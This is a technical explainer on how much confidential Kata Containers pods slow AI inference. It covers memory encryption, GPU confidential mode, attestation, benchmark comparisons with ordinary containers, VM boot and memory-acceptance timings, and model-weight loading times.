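# How much confidential Kata pods slow down AI inference: the measurements

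## What a confidential Kata pod adds to an ordinary container

A confidential Kata pod runs software on a machine whose owner cannot look inside the pod. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across a cluster of computers, starts and stops them in units called pods, each made up of one or a few containers. Kata Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod its own small virtual machine (VM). The pod is confidential when the processor also encrypts that VM's memory so that the host computer cannot read it.

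For AI, the main appeal of a confidential pod is that it protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A company that serves its model from a customer's data centre or from rented hardware ordinarily has to trust the people who administer the machines. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for confidential pods with GPUs, and one of the uses it lists is keeping proprietary weights on a customer's site out of reach of the customer's own administrators. The protection reduces speed somewhat, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on which setups are compared.

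### From a shared kernel to an encrypted machine

An ordinary container is a process running on the host's own Linux kernel. According to the Kata Containers documentation, a program called containerd pulls the image (the application's packaged files) and calls another program, runc, which sets up isolation features such as namespaces and system-call filters and then starts the process. With Kata, containerd instead calls the Kata runtime, which starts a VM with a separate kernel. A small program in the VM, the Kata agent, then starts the container there.

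A plain Kata pod protects the host from the workload but does little to protect the workload from the host, which can still read a normal VM's memory. This hardly matters in ordinary Kubernetes, where the infrastructure provider is trusted, but confidential computing drops that assumption, as Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* points out. A confidential VM therefore relies on processor features, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, that encrypt the VM's memory and check its integrity, so the host can run the VM without being able to read its memory.

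During inference, a large model's weights are held in GPU memory, which the CPU's encryption does not cover. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had their own confidential mode since the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and encrypts its traffic with the confidential VM.

Devices attached to the VM cannot read its encrypted memory, so data usually passes through a bounce buffer. The Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* describes this as temporary memory that a device can reach, with the processor copying data between it and the original location. In a confidential VM, the kernel forces all device traffic through such buffers, which sit outside the encrypted area. The extra copy takes time and processor capacity. Newer hardware may reduce this overhead. Superuser reported that at a 2025 conference, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser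 presented TDISP, which protects traffic on the PCIe connection itself, as having less overhead than bounce buffers.

Finally, a confidential Kata pod adds attestation. The hardware signs a report of what the VM has loaded, and an outside service checks the report before releasing any key. The Confidential Containers project supplies the software for this on top of Kata.

### One inference server, from request to first answer

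To serve a language model on one GPU, an operator submits a pod description that specifies one GPU and a runtime class, the Kubernetes setting that selects how a pod runs. The GPU guide from Kata Containers has one class for plain Kata, one for TDX and one for SEV-SNP. Kubernetes allocates a GPU, and the Kata runtime attaches it when the VM launches. NVIDIA's reference stack does not support attaching it later.

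The guest (the system inside the VM) then boots. Its first program finds the GPU, loads NVIDIA's driver, initialises the hardware and starts the Kata agent. An ordinary container skips all of this, because the host's kernel and driver are already running.

Next, the guest must pass attestation before it receives its secrets. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, an agent in the guest gathers evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest software and the workload, and ties it to a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can replay an old report. A key broker compares the evidence with reference values. If they match, it sends the key into the guest over a secure channel.

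A confidential pod also downloads and unpacks the container image inside the guest. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) explains that under plain Kata, the host downloads the image and shares the files with the guest. That would expose a confidential pod's files to the host. If the image registry requires a password, attestation has to come before the download, because the password is one of the protected secrets. If the image is public, attestation can wait until the server needs the key to the model.

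In the version that Red Hat described in June 2026, the guest downloads the image into a filesystem held in the VM's memory. The default allowance of 2 GB is too small for larger images, and Red Hat's example raises it to 48 GB. Kata's guide also advises operators to lengthen Kubernetes' two-minute default timeout, because a large download can take longer.

Next, the pod mounts or fetches the model weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only once it has the key, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*. The weights then move to the GPU over a path that is slower in confidential mode. After that, the inference server, such as vLLM or Triton, starts to answer requests. Attestation is typically over by this point. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 2026 benchmark post, describes it as a one-time event at start-up that adds no delay to individual requests.

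### Four layers of cost

Speed can disappear at four points on the way from an ordinary container to a large confidential deployment.

- Container to VM. The workload gets its own kernel and reaches memory, disk, network and GPU through virtualization.
- VM to confidential VM. The processor encrypts memory, and device traffic goes through bounce buffers.
- Normal to confidential GPU mode. Commands and data cross between processor and GPU in encrypted form.
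- One GPU to several. The GPUs have to exchange data with each other while the protection stays on.

Most published serving tests compare a confidential VM with a normal VM. Such a test leaves out the container-to-VM layer altogether, because both sides have already paid it. Whether the omission matters depends on where the operator starts. On bare metal, moving from runc to confidential Kata means paying for virtualization as well. In a public cloud the ordinary containers often sit inside a rented VM already, and much of that cost is in the baseline. (Confidential pods on rented VMs need a special arrangement, since most confidential hardware cannot start a confidential guest inside another VM. Confidential Containers' *Design Overview* describes the workaround, "peer pods", in which the software asks the cloud provider to start the confidential VM alongside.)

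The two middle layers, SEV-SNP and the GPU's confidential mode, are hard to measure separately. In Kata's GPU stack, the SEV-SNP runtime class works only with the GPU's confidential mode on, and the plain class works only with it off. An operator who follows the guide therefore switches both layers at once, and a test that does the same measures only their combined effect.

On Hopper machines, a confidential VM with multiple GPUs takes exclusive use of the switches that connect them. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs and can leave the switches outside the trusted area. NVIDIA's architecture also requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU pod has to take all of them. Operators therefore lose the flexibility to split a host between confidential and ordinary work, which tokens-per-second figures don't measure.

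### Combining losses

If each layer removes a share of the speed that the layer before it left over, the losses multiply. Take invented figures: an ordinary container delivers 1,000 tokens per second, the VM costs 2%, the confidential VM another 3%, and confidential GPU mode another 10%. The speed drops to 980, then to about 951, then to about 856. The total loss is 14.4%, slightly under the 15% that simple addition gives. In general,

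total loss = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

where a, b and c are the losses at each layer. A study that began with the normal VM would have reported 12.7% for the same system.

The formula is exact when each layer is measured on top of the previous ones, with the same model, hardware and load. If the figures come from different studies, the result is a guess. A bigger problem is that layers can interact, because a server does several things at once. For example, a processor might need 6 milliseconds to prepare each step, while the GPU spends 10 milliseconds computing the previous one. A VM that adds 3 milliseconds to the processor's work doesn't reduce throughput, and neither does memory encryption that adds 3 milliseconds by itself. Together they raise the processor's time to 12 milliseconds, so the GPU has to wait and throughput falls by a sixth. The formula predicts no loss, because each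 layer causes none by itself. It can also overestimate the loss when two slowdowns overlap in time and the longer one hides the shorter. Start-up delays should be left out of the multiplication, because they occur once per pod and not for every token.

### What serving benchmarks measure

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. Prefill on a long prompt gives the GPU a large block of work per command from the processor. A decode step can be very short, so a fixed delay on each command slows it proportionally more. NVIDIA's benchmark post also reports that the extra time needed to submit work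 in confidential mode affects small units of work most.

The two phases give two timings. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from the request's arrival to the first output token, including any wait in a queue. Time per output token (TPOT), which some sources call inter-token latency, is the average gap between tokens after that. An answer of n tokens takes roughly TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT. With a TTFT of 0.4 seconds and a TPOT of 20 milliseconds, 501 tokens take 10.4 seconds, of which decode takes 10.

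Which timing matters depends on the application. NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Sizing Benchmarking End to End Inference Systems* (2024) argues that only TTFT matters for a chat that streams its answer, because the text arrives faster than people read. When a program has to wait for the complete answer, for example to check it for toxic content before showing it, the total time matters.

Throughput is the number of output tokens a server produces per second across all requests, sometimes divided by the number of GPUs. A server that handles 32 requests at once with a time per output token (TPOT) of 20 milliseconds produces about 1,600 tokens per second during decode. Serving more requests at once usually raises throughput but makes each user wait longer per token, so a reported slowdown is hard to interpret without the number of simultaneous requests and the lengths of the prompt and answer.

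Percentages need care as well. Suppose throughput falls from 100 to 80 tokens per second. Divided by the normal speed, the drop of 20 is a 20% loss. Divided by the confidential speed, it is a 25% gap: the normal server is 25% faster. Both are correct, and a vendor or a critic can pick whichever suits. Throughput loss means the former,

throughput loss = (normal − confidential) / normal,

and a gap g that somebody has computed on the slower figure converts to a loss of g / (1 + g). The same ambiguity creeps in through timings. If TPOT rises from 10 to 12.5 milliseconds, each token takes 25% longer while each request's decoding speed falls by 20%. Signs can mislead too. NVIDIA's post puts a minus sign before its changes in throughput and in TPOT alike, although a slower server has a longer TPOT; the minus there presumably means "worse".

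### The evidence and its reach

The most direct evidence would come from running the same inference server on the same machine, both in an ordinary container and in a confidential Kata pod. This would measure the combined effect of every layer, including any interaction between them. Such tests are scarce, partly because the full stack is new. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its confidential-pod architecture to May 2026. Older comparisons of plain Kata with runc can show the effect of moving from a container to a VM, if the workload resembles inference.

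Comparing two runs that differ only in whether confidential mode is on is a good way to isolate the slowdown it causes. NVIDIA made this comparison with a large Qwen model in a VM on an HGX B300, a Blackwell Ultra machine. The server ran in a Docker container inside the VM, with no Kata pod, so the result covers the middle layers and the traffic between GPUs but not the move from container to VM. The B300 was also not on the list of supported GPUs when the pod architecture was released in May. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

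Academic and operator tests provide some of that repetition, each under its own conditions. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) used a single VM with one H100 and swapped several language models in and out of memory. Each swap sends weights over the slower path to the GPU, so the findings apply better to operators who rotate models than to those who keep one loaded. Tinfoil (2026), which runs every model it serves inside a hardware enclave, looked for earlier public measurements before making its own. It found only single-GPU tests on Hopper and one multi-GPU paper that used emulated drivers, and nothing for Blackwell.

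Component tests and microbenchmarks time one operation, such as a disk read or a copy to the GPU. They are the best way to find out why a server slows down. They are not enough on their own to predict the size of the slowdown, because a copy that takes ten times as long hardly matters to a server that rarely copies data.

NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* lists quantities for operators to measure on the target system but gives no figures. The list includes the time from scheduling to readiness, attestation and key-release delays, the time to decrypt and load the model, first-token latency and steady throughput. Of these, NVIDIA's B300 results table reports only steady throughput, along with TPOT.

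## Direct comparisons of Kata pods with other containers

Few published studies deal with the Kata runtime itself, and the four in the table below involve neither a GPU nor a language model. One is a literature review, and each of the other three proposes an alternative to Kata and uses Kata as the baseline.

In a seminar paper from the Technical University of Munich, Jin and Wiedner (*Kata Container*, 2025) reviewed measurements of plain Kata's network speed. Song, Zhang and colleagues (*Shielded but Lightweight*, 2026) compared Kata with Fasco, their own container design, on an Arm development board. Lu, Sun and colleagues (*Arca*, 2026) compared Confidential Containers with their own design on Intel and AMD servers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, 2026) measured how much memory confidential pods use.

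| Source | Type of Kata pod | Compared with | Result for Kata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Wiedner | Plain | runc | Network throughput loss of under 1% to 18%, with one outlier of 80%; latency up to 35% worse |
| Song, Zhang and colleagues, Hackbench | Plain | runc | 27% to 32% more time |
| Song, Zhang and colleagues, UnixBench | Plain | Fasco | Index 59% lower |
| Lu and colleagues, Intel server | Confidential (TDX) | Arca | Slower in most tests, level in some |
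| Lu and colleagues, AMD server | Confidential (SEV, without SNP) | Arca | Level or slightly slower |
| Yang and colleagues | Confidential (TDX) | Pods that share one confidential VM | About 2,075 MB per idle pod, against 2 MB |

Only the two rows with runc compare Kata with an ordinary container, and both concern plain Kata.

### Network traffic under plain Kata

Jin and Wiedner asked whether Kata suits network functions, such as firewalls and routers, that telecom companies run as software on standard servers. They ran no tests of their own. In most of the studies they cite, Kata's throughput was fairly close to runc's. The outlier is a test of simple reads from an in-memory data store, where Kata had only a fifth of runc's throughput.

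Message size may explain much of the spread. Data for a Kata pod has to pass through a virtual network card as well as the host's own network software, and each step takes some time even when there is little data. That time is a larger share of the total for a read of one small value than for a bulk transfer.

A language-model server that streams its answers also sends small messages, but at the 1,600 tokens per second of the earlier example, it sends at most 1,600 of them a second. An in-memory store can handle tens of thousands of reads a second or more. The 80% loss is therefore probably a poor estimate of the slowdown in token streaming.

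Jin and Wiedner also describe ways to recover speed. One is SR-IOV, which gives a VM direct access to a share of the physical network card. In the research they cite, it nearly restores native performance. A confidential pod would benefit less because its data still has to go through a bounce buffer.

The paper doesn't measure Kata with trusted hardware, but argues that frequent switches between the protected and unprotected sides should slow down network-heavy work. Its examples of trusted hardware are Intel's SGX, which protects part of an application, and Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into two worlds. By contrast, *NACRE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kernel inside a confidential VM can handle ordinary system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) without leaving the VM. Switching could still slow down network traffic, which does involve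 the host.

### UnixBench and the problem of a rival's baseline

UnixBench is a collection of small programs that stress the processor and the operating system. Dhrystone tests integer arithmetic and Whetstone tests floating-point arithmetic. Most of the others repeat basic operating-system work: copying files, sending data between processes through a pipe, switching between processes, starting new ones, running shell scripts and making system calls. UnixBench scores each result relative to an old reference machine, and the overall index is the geometric mean of the scores.

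None of these programs uses a GPU. An inference server relies on some of the same operations, for instance when its web front end hands a request to the process that drives the GPU. These operations usually take up little of a request's total time, so the gap in tokens per second can be small even when the UnixBench gap is large.

On the Arm board, Fasco reached an index of 419.2 and Kata 173.6. The two were nearly level in Dhrystone and Whetstone, so the operating-system tests produced the gap. The standard index combines 12 tests. If Kata had matched Fasco in the two arithmetic tests, it would have averaged about 35% of Fasco's score in the other ten (0.414 to the power of 12/10).

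On the largest workload in Hackbench, a benchmark in which groups of processes send each other messages, Kata took 2.47 seconds, runc 1.95 and Docker 1.11. Kata therefore took 27% longer than runc and 123% longer than Docker. Docker normally starts its containers through runc, so the two should perform about the same. The only explanation Song, Zhang and colleagues suggest is that runc's isolation features may add overhead. Until somebody explains the difference, neither percentage is a safe estimate of how much Kata slows down workloads.

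The paper calls its baseline "Kata" in some places and "CoCo", short for Confidential Containers, in others. It must have been plain Kata on this board, because the RK3588 chip lacks Arm's hardware for confidential VMs. The authors used an emulator to check that Fasco's protection works, so the results include no memory protection overhead for either Kata or Fasco. The chip also has four fast cores and four slow ones, so a score can depend on which cores run the work. The paper's summary table lists the overhead of "Coco/Kata" as about 40%, without showing how the authors calculated it.

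Lu and colleagues did use confidential hardware. Their design, Arca, puts the confidential VM inside the container instead of the other way round. An ordinary Docker container runs QEMU, which launches a confidential VM containing the protected program and a slimmed-down guest system. They tested both designs with TDX on a server with an Intel Xeon Platinum 8558 and 256 GB of memory, and with SEV on a server with an AMD EPYC 7401 and 64 GB.

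With TDX, Arca had its clearest lead in process switching. It was also ahead in system calls, process creation, file writing and copying, and some of the arithmetic tests. Floating-point results were nearly identical, and Confidential Containers were slightly ahead in the pipe test. With SEV, the two designs scored almost the same, apart from small leads for Arca in process switching, system calls and file operations. Lu and colleagues plot the scores and discuss which design scored higher, but they don't give percentages for the differences.

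The AMD result has limited relevance to current GPU pods. The EPYC 7401 dates from 2017 and supports the original SEV, which lacks the integrity protection that SEV-SNP added. The oldest AMD processors on NVIDIA's list for confidential pods are from the later 7003 series.

Lu and colleagues attribute Arca's lead to its having fewer software layers. They argue that container isolation inside the VM adds a check to every system call in Confidential Containers. This could explain the system-call results, but not Arca's lead in arithmetic on the Intel server, because arithmetic loops make hardly any system calls. That lead also disappeared on the AMD server, and on the Intel server it was absent from one of two closely related versions of Dhrystone. A different guest kernel, a different number of virtual processors or noise would explain this pattern at least as well. Lu and colleagues customised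 Arca's guest kernel, and they do not give the version of Confidential Containers, the number of virtual processors or the number of runs.

Baselines of this kind need care because even researchers acting in good faith tune their own system, which they know well, and may leave the competing one at its default settings. By default, a Kata pod gets one virtual processor and 2 GB of memory. A benchmark that runs several processes at once will perform worse under those limits, which an operator could raise by changing two lines of configuration.

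Even a fair comparison with Arca would not show how much overhead a confidential pod has relative to an ordinary container, because Arca and Confidential Containers both use confidential VMs, and the overhead of the VM cancels out. Lu and colleagues ran no ordinary container in their TDX and SEV tests.

### Memory per pod

Yang and colleagues measured the memory use of confidential pods by starting more and more of them, each with a container that did nothing but sleep. Every pod under Confidential Containers 0.15.0 took about 2,075 MB. In their background section, they put the figure at about 2 GB, for the guest kernel, the supporting software and the attestation agent.

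The number is therefore measured, but it probably reflects a setting more than a need. Kata's default VM size is 2,048 MB, only 27 MB less. The test seems to have recovered the size of the VM that Kata requested, plus a little overhead on the host. A smaller VM might have run the same idle container. (The hardware description also contains an error somewhere. Yang and colleagues call their processors Ice Lake, an Intel server generation that came out before TDX.)

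The paper's own system, dstack-capsule, puts many pods inside one confidential VM. It uses 793 MB of memory once per machine, plus about 2 MB for each additional idle pod. By the paper's calculation, a 64 GB host runs out of memory at roughly 30 pods under Confidential Containers. dstack-capsule reached 86 before it hit a Kubernetes pod limit. Its pods are less strongly separated because they share a kernel, and the paper acknowledges that a compromised pod could do more damage than it could in its own VM.

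This comparison matters much less for GPU inference. A server with eight GPUs can hold at most eight pods that each need a whole GPU. At 2,075 MB each, they would use 16.6 GB, and such a server typically has a terabyte or more of memory. The memory that the operator assigns for the image and the model is larger. In a guide to confidential GPUs on its OpenShift platform, Red Hat (2026) assigns 32,768 MB to a sample pod whose program only adds two lists of 50,000 numbers. The Red Hat example mentioned earlier assigns 48 GB.

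### The missing benchmark of a GPU pod

No public test appears to compare a language model served in a confidential GPU pod with the same model served in an ordinary container on the same machine. Searches of NVIDIA's and Red Hat's material and recent papers found none, though a 2026 conference talk could include one.

Red Hat's engineers completed a demonstration of the vLLM inference server on a confidential GPU for NVIDIA's GTC conference. The only acceptance criterion in their project ticket, *NVIDIA GTC demo using VLLM server*, is that the server runs.

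NVIDIA also makes general claims about speed. It promises in its reference architecture that companies can control inference costs "without compromising on accuracy and performance", and it advertises "near-native performance" on its *Confidential AI Solutions* product page. According to Superuser's account of Zvonko Kaiser's 2025 talk, NVIDIA's tools make bare metal, Kata and confidential containers "feel the same" to an AI pipeline, but that describes how people use them, not how fast they run. The obvious measurement to compare with these claims is NVIDIA's B300 result, but it comes from Docker inside a VM, not a Kata pod.

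Independent researchers have also tested VMs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared confidential and normal serving on Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) made the same comparison on one physical host, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the VM's TDX protection.

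These results may well carry over to a pod that has already loaded its model. In both cases a guest kernel drives a GPU that the host has handed over to the VM, and Kata's agent does little once the container is running. But differences in configuration could matter. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% with a well-configured stack and 30–40% with stock software. If a pod's guest image or default settings interfere with the tuning, the slowdown could be far larger than any caused by Kata's design.

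### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test needs one server, one GPU and one model, served in four set-ups:

- an ordinary container under runc, with the GPU in normal mode;
- a plain Kata pod, with the GPU in normal mode;
- a confidential Kata pod, with the GPU in normal mode;
- a confidential Kata pod, with the GPU in confidential mode.

Each set-up after the first adds one of the layers described earlier.

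Kata's GPU guide does not support a confidential pod with a normal GPU, so a partial substitute would be to compare plain and confidential Kata pods without a GPU. Both could run the server's web front end, request scheduling and text processing, with a dummy process that returns tokens at a fixed pace. This would show how much memory encryption slows the processor's work, but not how much of that slowdown would overlap with the GPU's computing time and so add no delay.

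It would also be useful to test a fifth set-up that runs Docker inside a confidential VM, with the same server software and the GPU in confidential mode. If it performs like the confidential pod, operators can use the existing VM benchmarks to plan for pods. Otherwise, the gap is due to Kata or its configuration.

The set-ups cannot run side by side because NVIDIA does not support mixing confidential and normal GPUs on one host. According to Red Hat's guide, all the GPUs on a machine must serve the same runtime class until the operator reconfigures them. Switching from runc to Kata also moves the GPU driver from the host to the guest. The testers should therefore cycle through the set-ups several times in varying order, so that gradual changes, such as in temperature, do not favour one of them.

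The software should match as closely as possible across set-ups. NVIDIA's stack uses kernel 6.18.5 in the guest and accepts 6.17 or later on the host, so the testers could run 6.18 on both and install the same GPU driver version. Every set-up also needs enough memory and the same number of physical processor cores, in the same part of the machine.

The load should range from a single request to more than the server can handle, with both short and long prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the larger of their two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, which a test at one light load would not show. Given Asad and Grunseid's findings on stock software, each set-up should run once with default settings and once with tuned ones. NVIDIA's checklist for such benchmarks includes throughput, TTFT, TPOT, GPU utilisation and the latency of the slowest 5% and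 1% of requests. Start-up time should be measured separately.

Measuring a small loss also requires many runs. If the throughput of single runs varies with a standard deviation of 2%, ten runs per set-up are enough to measure the difference between two set-ups to within about 2 percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish a 1% loss from none. Forty runs per set-up would narrow the margin to about 1 point.

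## How long a confidential pod takes to start

A confidential pod that runs a small program can be ready in less than 20 seconds. One that serves a large language model may need several minutes, and with default software most of that time goes into loading the model.

Segarra, Feldman-Fitzthum and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few tests of complete confidential pods, in *Serverless confidential containers*. They adapted Knative, a system that runs short functions on demand, to Confidential Containers. Starting one function from an encrypted image, with attestation, took up to 17 seconds. Starting 16 at once took more than three minutes, 20 times as long as without confidential computing. Starting them one after another, at 17 seconds each, would have taken about four and a half minutes, so starting them together saved little time.

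A GPU pod goes through the same stages, but it also has to start a GPU driver, download a much larger image and load the weights. Most timings of the individual stages come from VMs without Kata.

### Measuring and encrypting the first code

In a normal VM, the host copies the first code into memory and runs it. The owner of a confidential VM can't trust the host to copy the right code, so the hardware has to record what the host loaded. Holmes, Waterman and Williams (2024), in *SEVeriFast*, describe how this works on AMD chips, where a small separate core called the security processor handles the launch:

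1. The host asks the security processor for a new memory encryption key.
2. The host points it to the guest's initial code and data. The security processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of them, adds it to the launch measurement and encrypts that memory with the new key. Holmes and colleagues call this step pre-encryption.
3. The host closes the launch and can no longer add anything to the encrypted memory.
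4. The guest starts and takes control of the rest of its memory.

The attestation report later includes the launch measurement, which lets a verifier detect altered code. Intel's TDX follows a similar sequence but uses a trusted software module instead of the security processor.

Holmes and colleagues found that pre-encryption runs at only about 4 MB per second, taking about 0.26 seconds for 1 MB of firmware and 5.65 seconds for a 23 MB kernel. QEMU can avoid most of this delay by pre-encrypting only the firmware and a hash of the kernel. The firmware then hashes the kernel again on the much faster main processor and compares the two hashes.

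The time for that second hash depends on the software. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that measuring a guest kernel can take up to 1.1 seconds. *Wallet* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that work, gives the likely reason, which is that the prototype did not use the processor's built-in hashing instructions. Holmes and colleagues used these instructions in the guest, and estimate that hashing a kernel and its initial disk on the host takes at most 23 milliseconds. The 1.1 seconds is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical time.

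### Accepting memory

Pre-encryption covers only the memory the guest needs to start booting. The guest must accept every other page before using it. Accepting a page confirms which physical memory the host has assigned to it and lets the hardware detect any later change to that assignment.

Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential VMs Explained*, timed memory acceptance with a program that allocates 32 GB. On its first run, the program took 28.1 seconds in an SEV-SNP guest and 17.6 seconds in a normal VM on the same machine. With TDX, it took 29.1 seconds, compared with 15.2 in a normal VM. On the second run, when the guest had already accepted the pages, the difference was less than 5%. Acceptance added about 0.33 seconds per gigabyte with SEV-SNP and 0.43 with TDX, once per boot. A pod that unpacks a large image into memory will have this delay during start-up.

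Page size greatly affects how long a guest takes to accept its memory. In Holmes and colleagues' 256 MB guest, switching on large pages cut acceptance time from over 60 milliseconds to less than one. Sabanic and colleagues accepted memory in 4 KB pages at 24 microseconds each, and preparing 16 GB in advance added 238 seconds to their prototype's boot. That is far longer than it would take at Misono and colleagues' rate, so the delay probably reflects the prototype more than SEV-SNP.

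### Boot time

Sabanic and colleagues found that a confidential VM with SEV-SNP took about 8.3 seconds to boot and a normal VM took 3.7 seconds. They were designing Hacher, later renamed Wallet, which runs many short functions inside one confidential VM. An ordinary Kata container started in 1.4 seconds on the same server. The gap between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds doesn't isolate the delay that confidentiality adds to Kata, because the confidential and normal VMs both ran general-purpose Ubuntu, and Kata's guest system is much smaller.

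Misono and colleagues varied the amount of memory, which matters more for AI servers. They gave each VM eight virtual processors and report the median of ten boots, in seconds:

| Guest memory | Normal VM, AMD | SEV-SNP, kernel 6.8 | SEV-SNP, kernel 6.9 | Normal VM, Intel | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 4.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| 64 GB | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| 256 GB | 5.2 | 10.0 | 30.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 |

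On the AMD host with the newer kernel, a guest with 256 GB of memory took 31 seconds to start, and 21 of those passed before it ran its first instruction. Misono and colleagues trace the growth in startup time with memory size to the host, which separates all of the guest's memory from its own before launch. They rule out measuring the guest's memory as the cause, because the guest accepts most of its pages later.

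Between 128 and 256 GB, each additional gigabyte of memory added about 0.08 seconds to boot time with SEV-SNP on the newer kernel and 0.04 seconds with TDX. If this trend continued, a 1,024 GB guest would take around 94 seconds to boot with SEV-SNP and 56 with TDX. A pod might need that much memory if its model needs all eight of a server's GPUs. The host kernels were 2024 development versions, and later ones may handle memory differently.

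None of these VMs had a GPU. A GPU may slow the normal VM's startup as well, because the host usually has to lock all of the VM's memory in place before giving it a device. The guest also needs time to start the GPU driver. Starting background services took 5.6 seconds of the 24-second TDX boot, but NVIDIA's guest for Kata starts fewer of them than a general-purpose system.

The test command in the Kata Containers GPU guide waits up to 60 seconds for a pod with 16 GB of memory to become ready, which gives a rough idea of what the developers expect from a small GPU pod. That limit covers starting the VM, setting up the GPU driver and downloading a small sample image, but not attestation, which the sample skips. The pod may well start much faster.

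### Whether firmware causes the delay

When Holmes and colleagues booted SEV-SNP guests in QEMU, the standard firmware, OVMF, ran for about 3.2 seconds, and pre-encryption took another 0.29 seconds. OVMF goes through the start-up steps of a physical computer, many of which a VM doesn't need. SEVeriFast replaces it with a 13 KB program that only sets up encrypted memory and checks the kernel. It ran for 20 to 33 milliseconds, pre-encryption fell to 8 milliseconds, and the total time to boot and attest dropped by 86% to 93%.

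These results made the firmware look like the main cause of the delay. Tobin Feldman-Fitzthum, a co-founder of Confidential Containers, examined the claim in a developer conference talk, *Is OVMF too slow for Serverless Confidential Computing?* (2024). The slides trace much of the delay to how QEMU emulates flash memory. While setting up a storage device, the firmware saved some settings to this emulated flash, and each write was slow under SEV-SNP. A virtual random-number device, which Kata included, caused the same slow writes. With a newer host kernel, the writes were no longer slow. Page acceptance still took some time, but less than expected. Feldman-Fitzthum concluded that OVMF was "not inherently slow" and recommended removing the random-number device from Kata.

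Misono and colleagues' results support this. The firmware took 3.8 seconds on their 6.8 kernel, the same build that Feldman-Fitzthum used for the slow case, and 1.1 seconds on 6.9, close to the 0.9 seconds in a normal VM. Total boot time still went up, because preparing the guest's memory took much longer on the newer kernel. Replacing the firmware to speed up a 256 GB guest would now save about one second out of 31.

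Holmes and colleagues also found that SEV-SNP guests queue for the security processor, which has only one core and which every guest must use during launch. When 50 SEVeriFast guests started at once, the average boot time rose to about 1.8 seconds. This queue can explain only a small part of the three minutes that Segarra and colleagues measured for 16 pods. At 0.29 seconds of pre-encryption each, 16 guests would occupy the security processor for less than five seconds.

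### New containers inside a running VM

Niroula, Shan and Ding (2026) found in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* that confidential VMs add no inherent delay when a new container starts, which seems to contradict these results. In their detailed tests, which used normal VMs, runc took 44 milliseconds to start a container with one virtual processor and just over 60 milliseconds with several.

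The results differ because the timing began at different points. Niroula and colleagues timed container starts inside a VM that was already running and already had the image stored. They left out VM boot and attestation, for which they cite Misono and colleagues. Their design runs many containers of the same function in one confidential VM, so the VM boots once for all of them. Under Kata, every new pod has to wait for its own VM to boot.

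Their result does apply when the inference server crashes. Kubernetes normally restarts a failed container within its existing pod, which under Kata means within the same VM. The server can then restart without booting the VM again, although it has to reload the weights.

### Attestation

Producing the signed report takes little time. Sabanic and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds on their AMD server, and Niroula and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the time typically below 10 milliseconds. In Holmes and colleagues' tests, the whole exchange took about 200 milliseconds, including sending the report to a server on the same machine, checking it and returning a secret.

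Sabanic and colleagues also describe attestation as taking seconds, but that total includes measuring the software. Adding the 1.1 seconds for the kernel to their boot time of 8.3 seconds could count the same work twice, since booting a confidential VM already includes measuring its initial state.

For GPU pods, the key broker in the setup Kata's guide describes checks the GPU's evidence through an online NVIDIA service, so the delay also depends on the network and that service. If the service is unreachable, a pod that needs a key cannot finish starting. In this setup, attestation also switches the GPU into a state where it accepts work.

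### Downloading the image inside the guest

An ordinary container often skips the download because the host keeps copies of images it has used before. A confidential pod cannot simply use those copies. Confidential Containers has listed this as a limitation, saying that each pod must download its images separately inside the guest. Two identical pods on the same server therefore download the same image twice, and a replacement pod downloads it again.

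Pulling the image for an inference server can take minutes, because it typically contains several gigabytes of GPU libraries. A 15 GB image, for example, would take 120 seconds to download at 1 gigabit per second, or 12 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The guest then has to unpack the files, which takes more processor time.

Two timers limit how long startup may take. Kubernetes may stop waiting for the pod after two minutes by default. Kata also limits how long creating a container may take, and its NVIDIA configurations set that limit to 1,200 seconds (20 minutes). The longer Kata limit helps only if the operator also raises the Kubernetes limit. At 1 gigabit per second, 1,200 seconds is enough to download 150 GB, so the setting leaves a wide margin for slow registries and large images. It does not indicate how long pods usually take to start.

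### Loading the weights

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports how long GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, takes to load into a confidential GPU. The model's weights take up 59 GiB (about 63 GB). Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, a company that offers confidential cloud computing, used confidential VMs with TDX but without Kata. They tested a B300 and an RTX Pro 6000, both NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs.

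| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default with 8 threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Pool of 8 GPU contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
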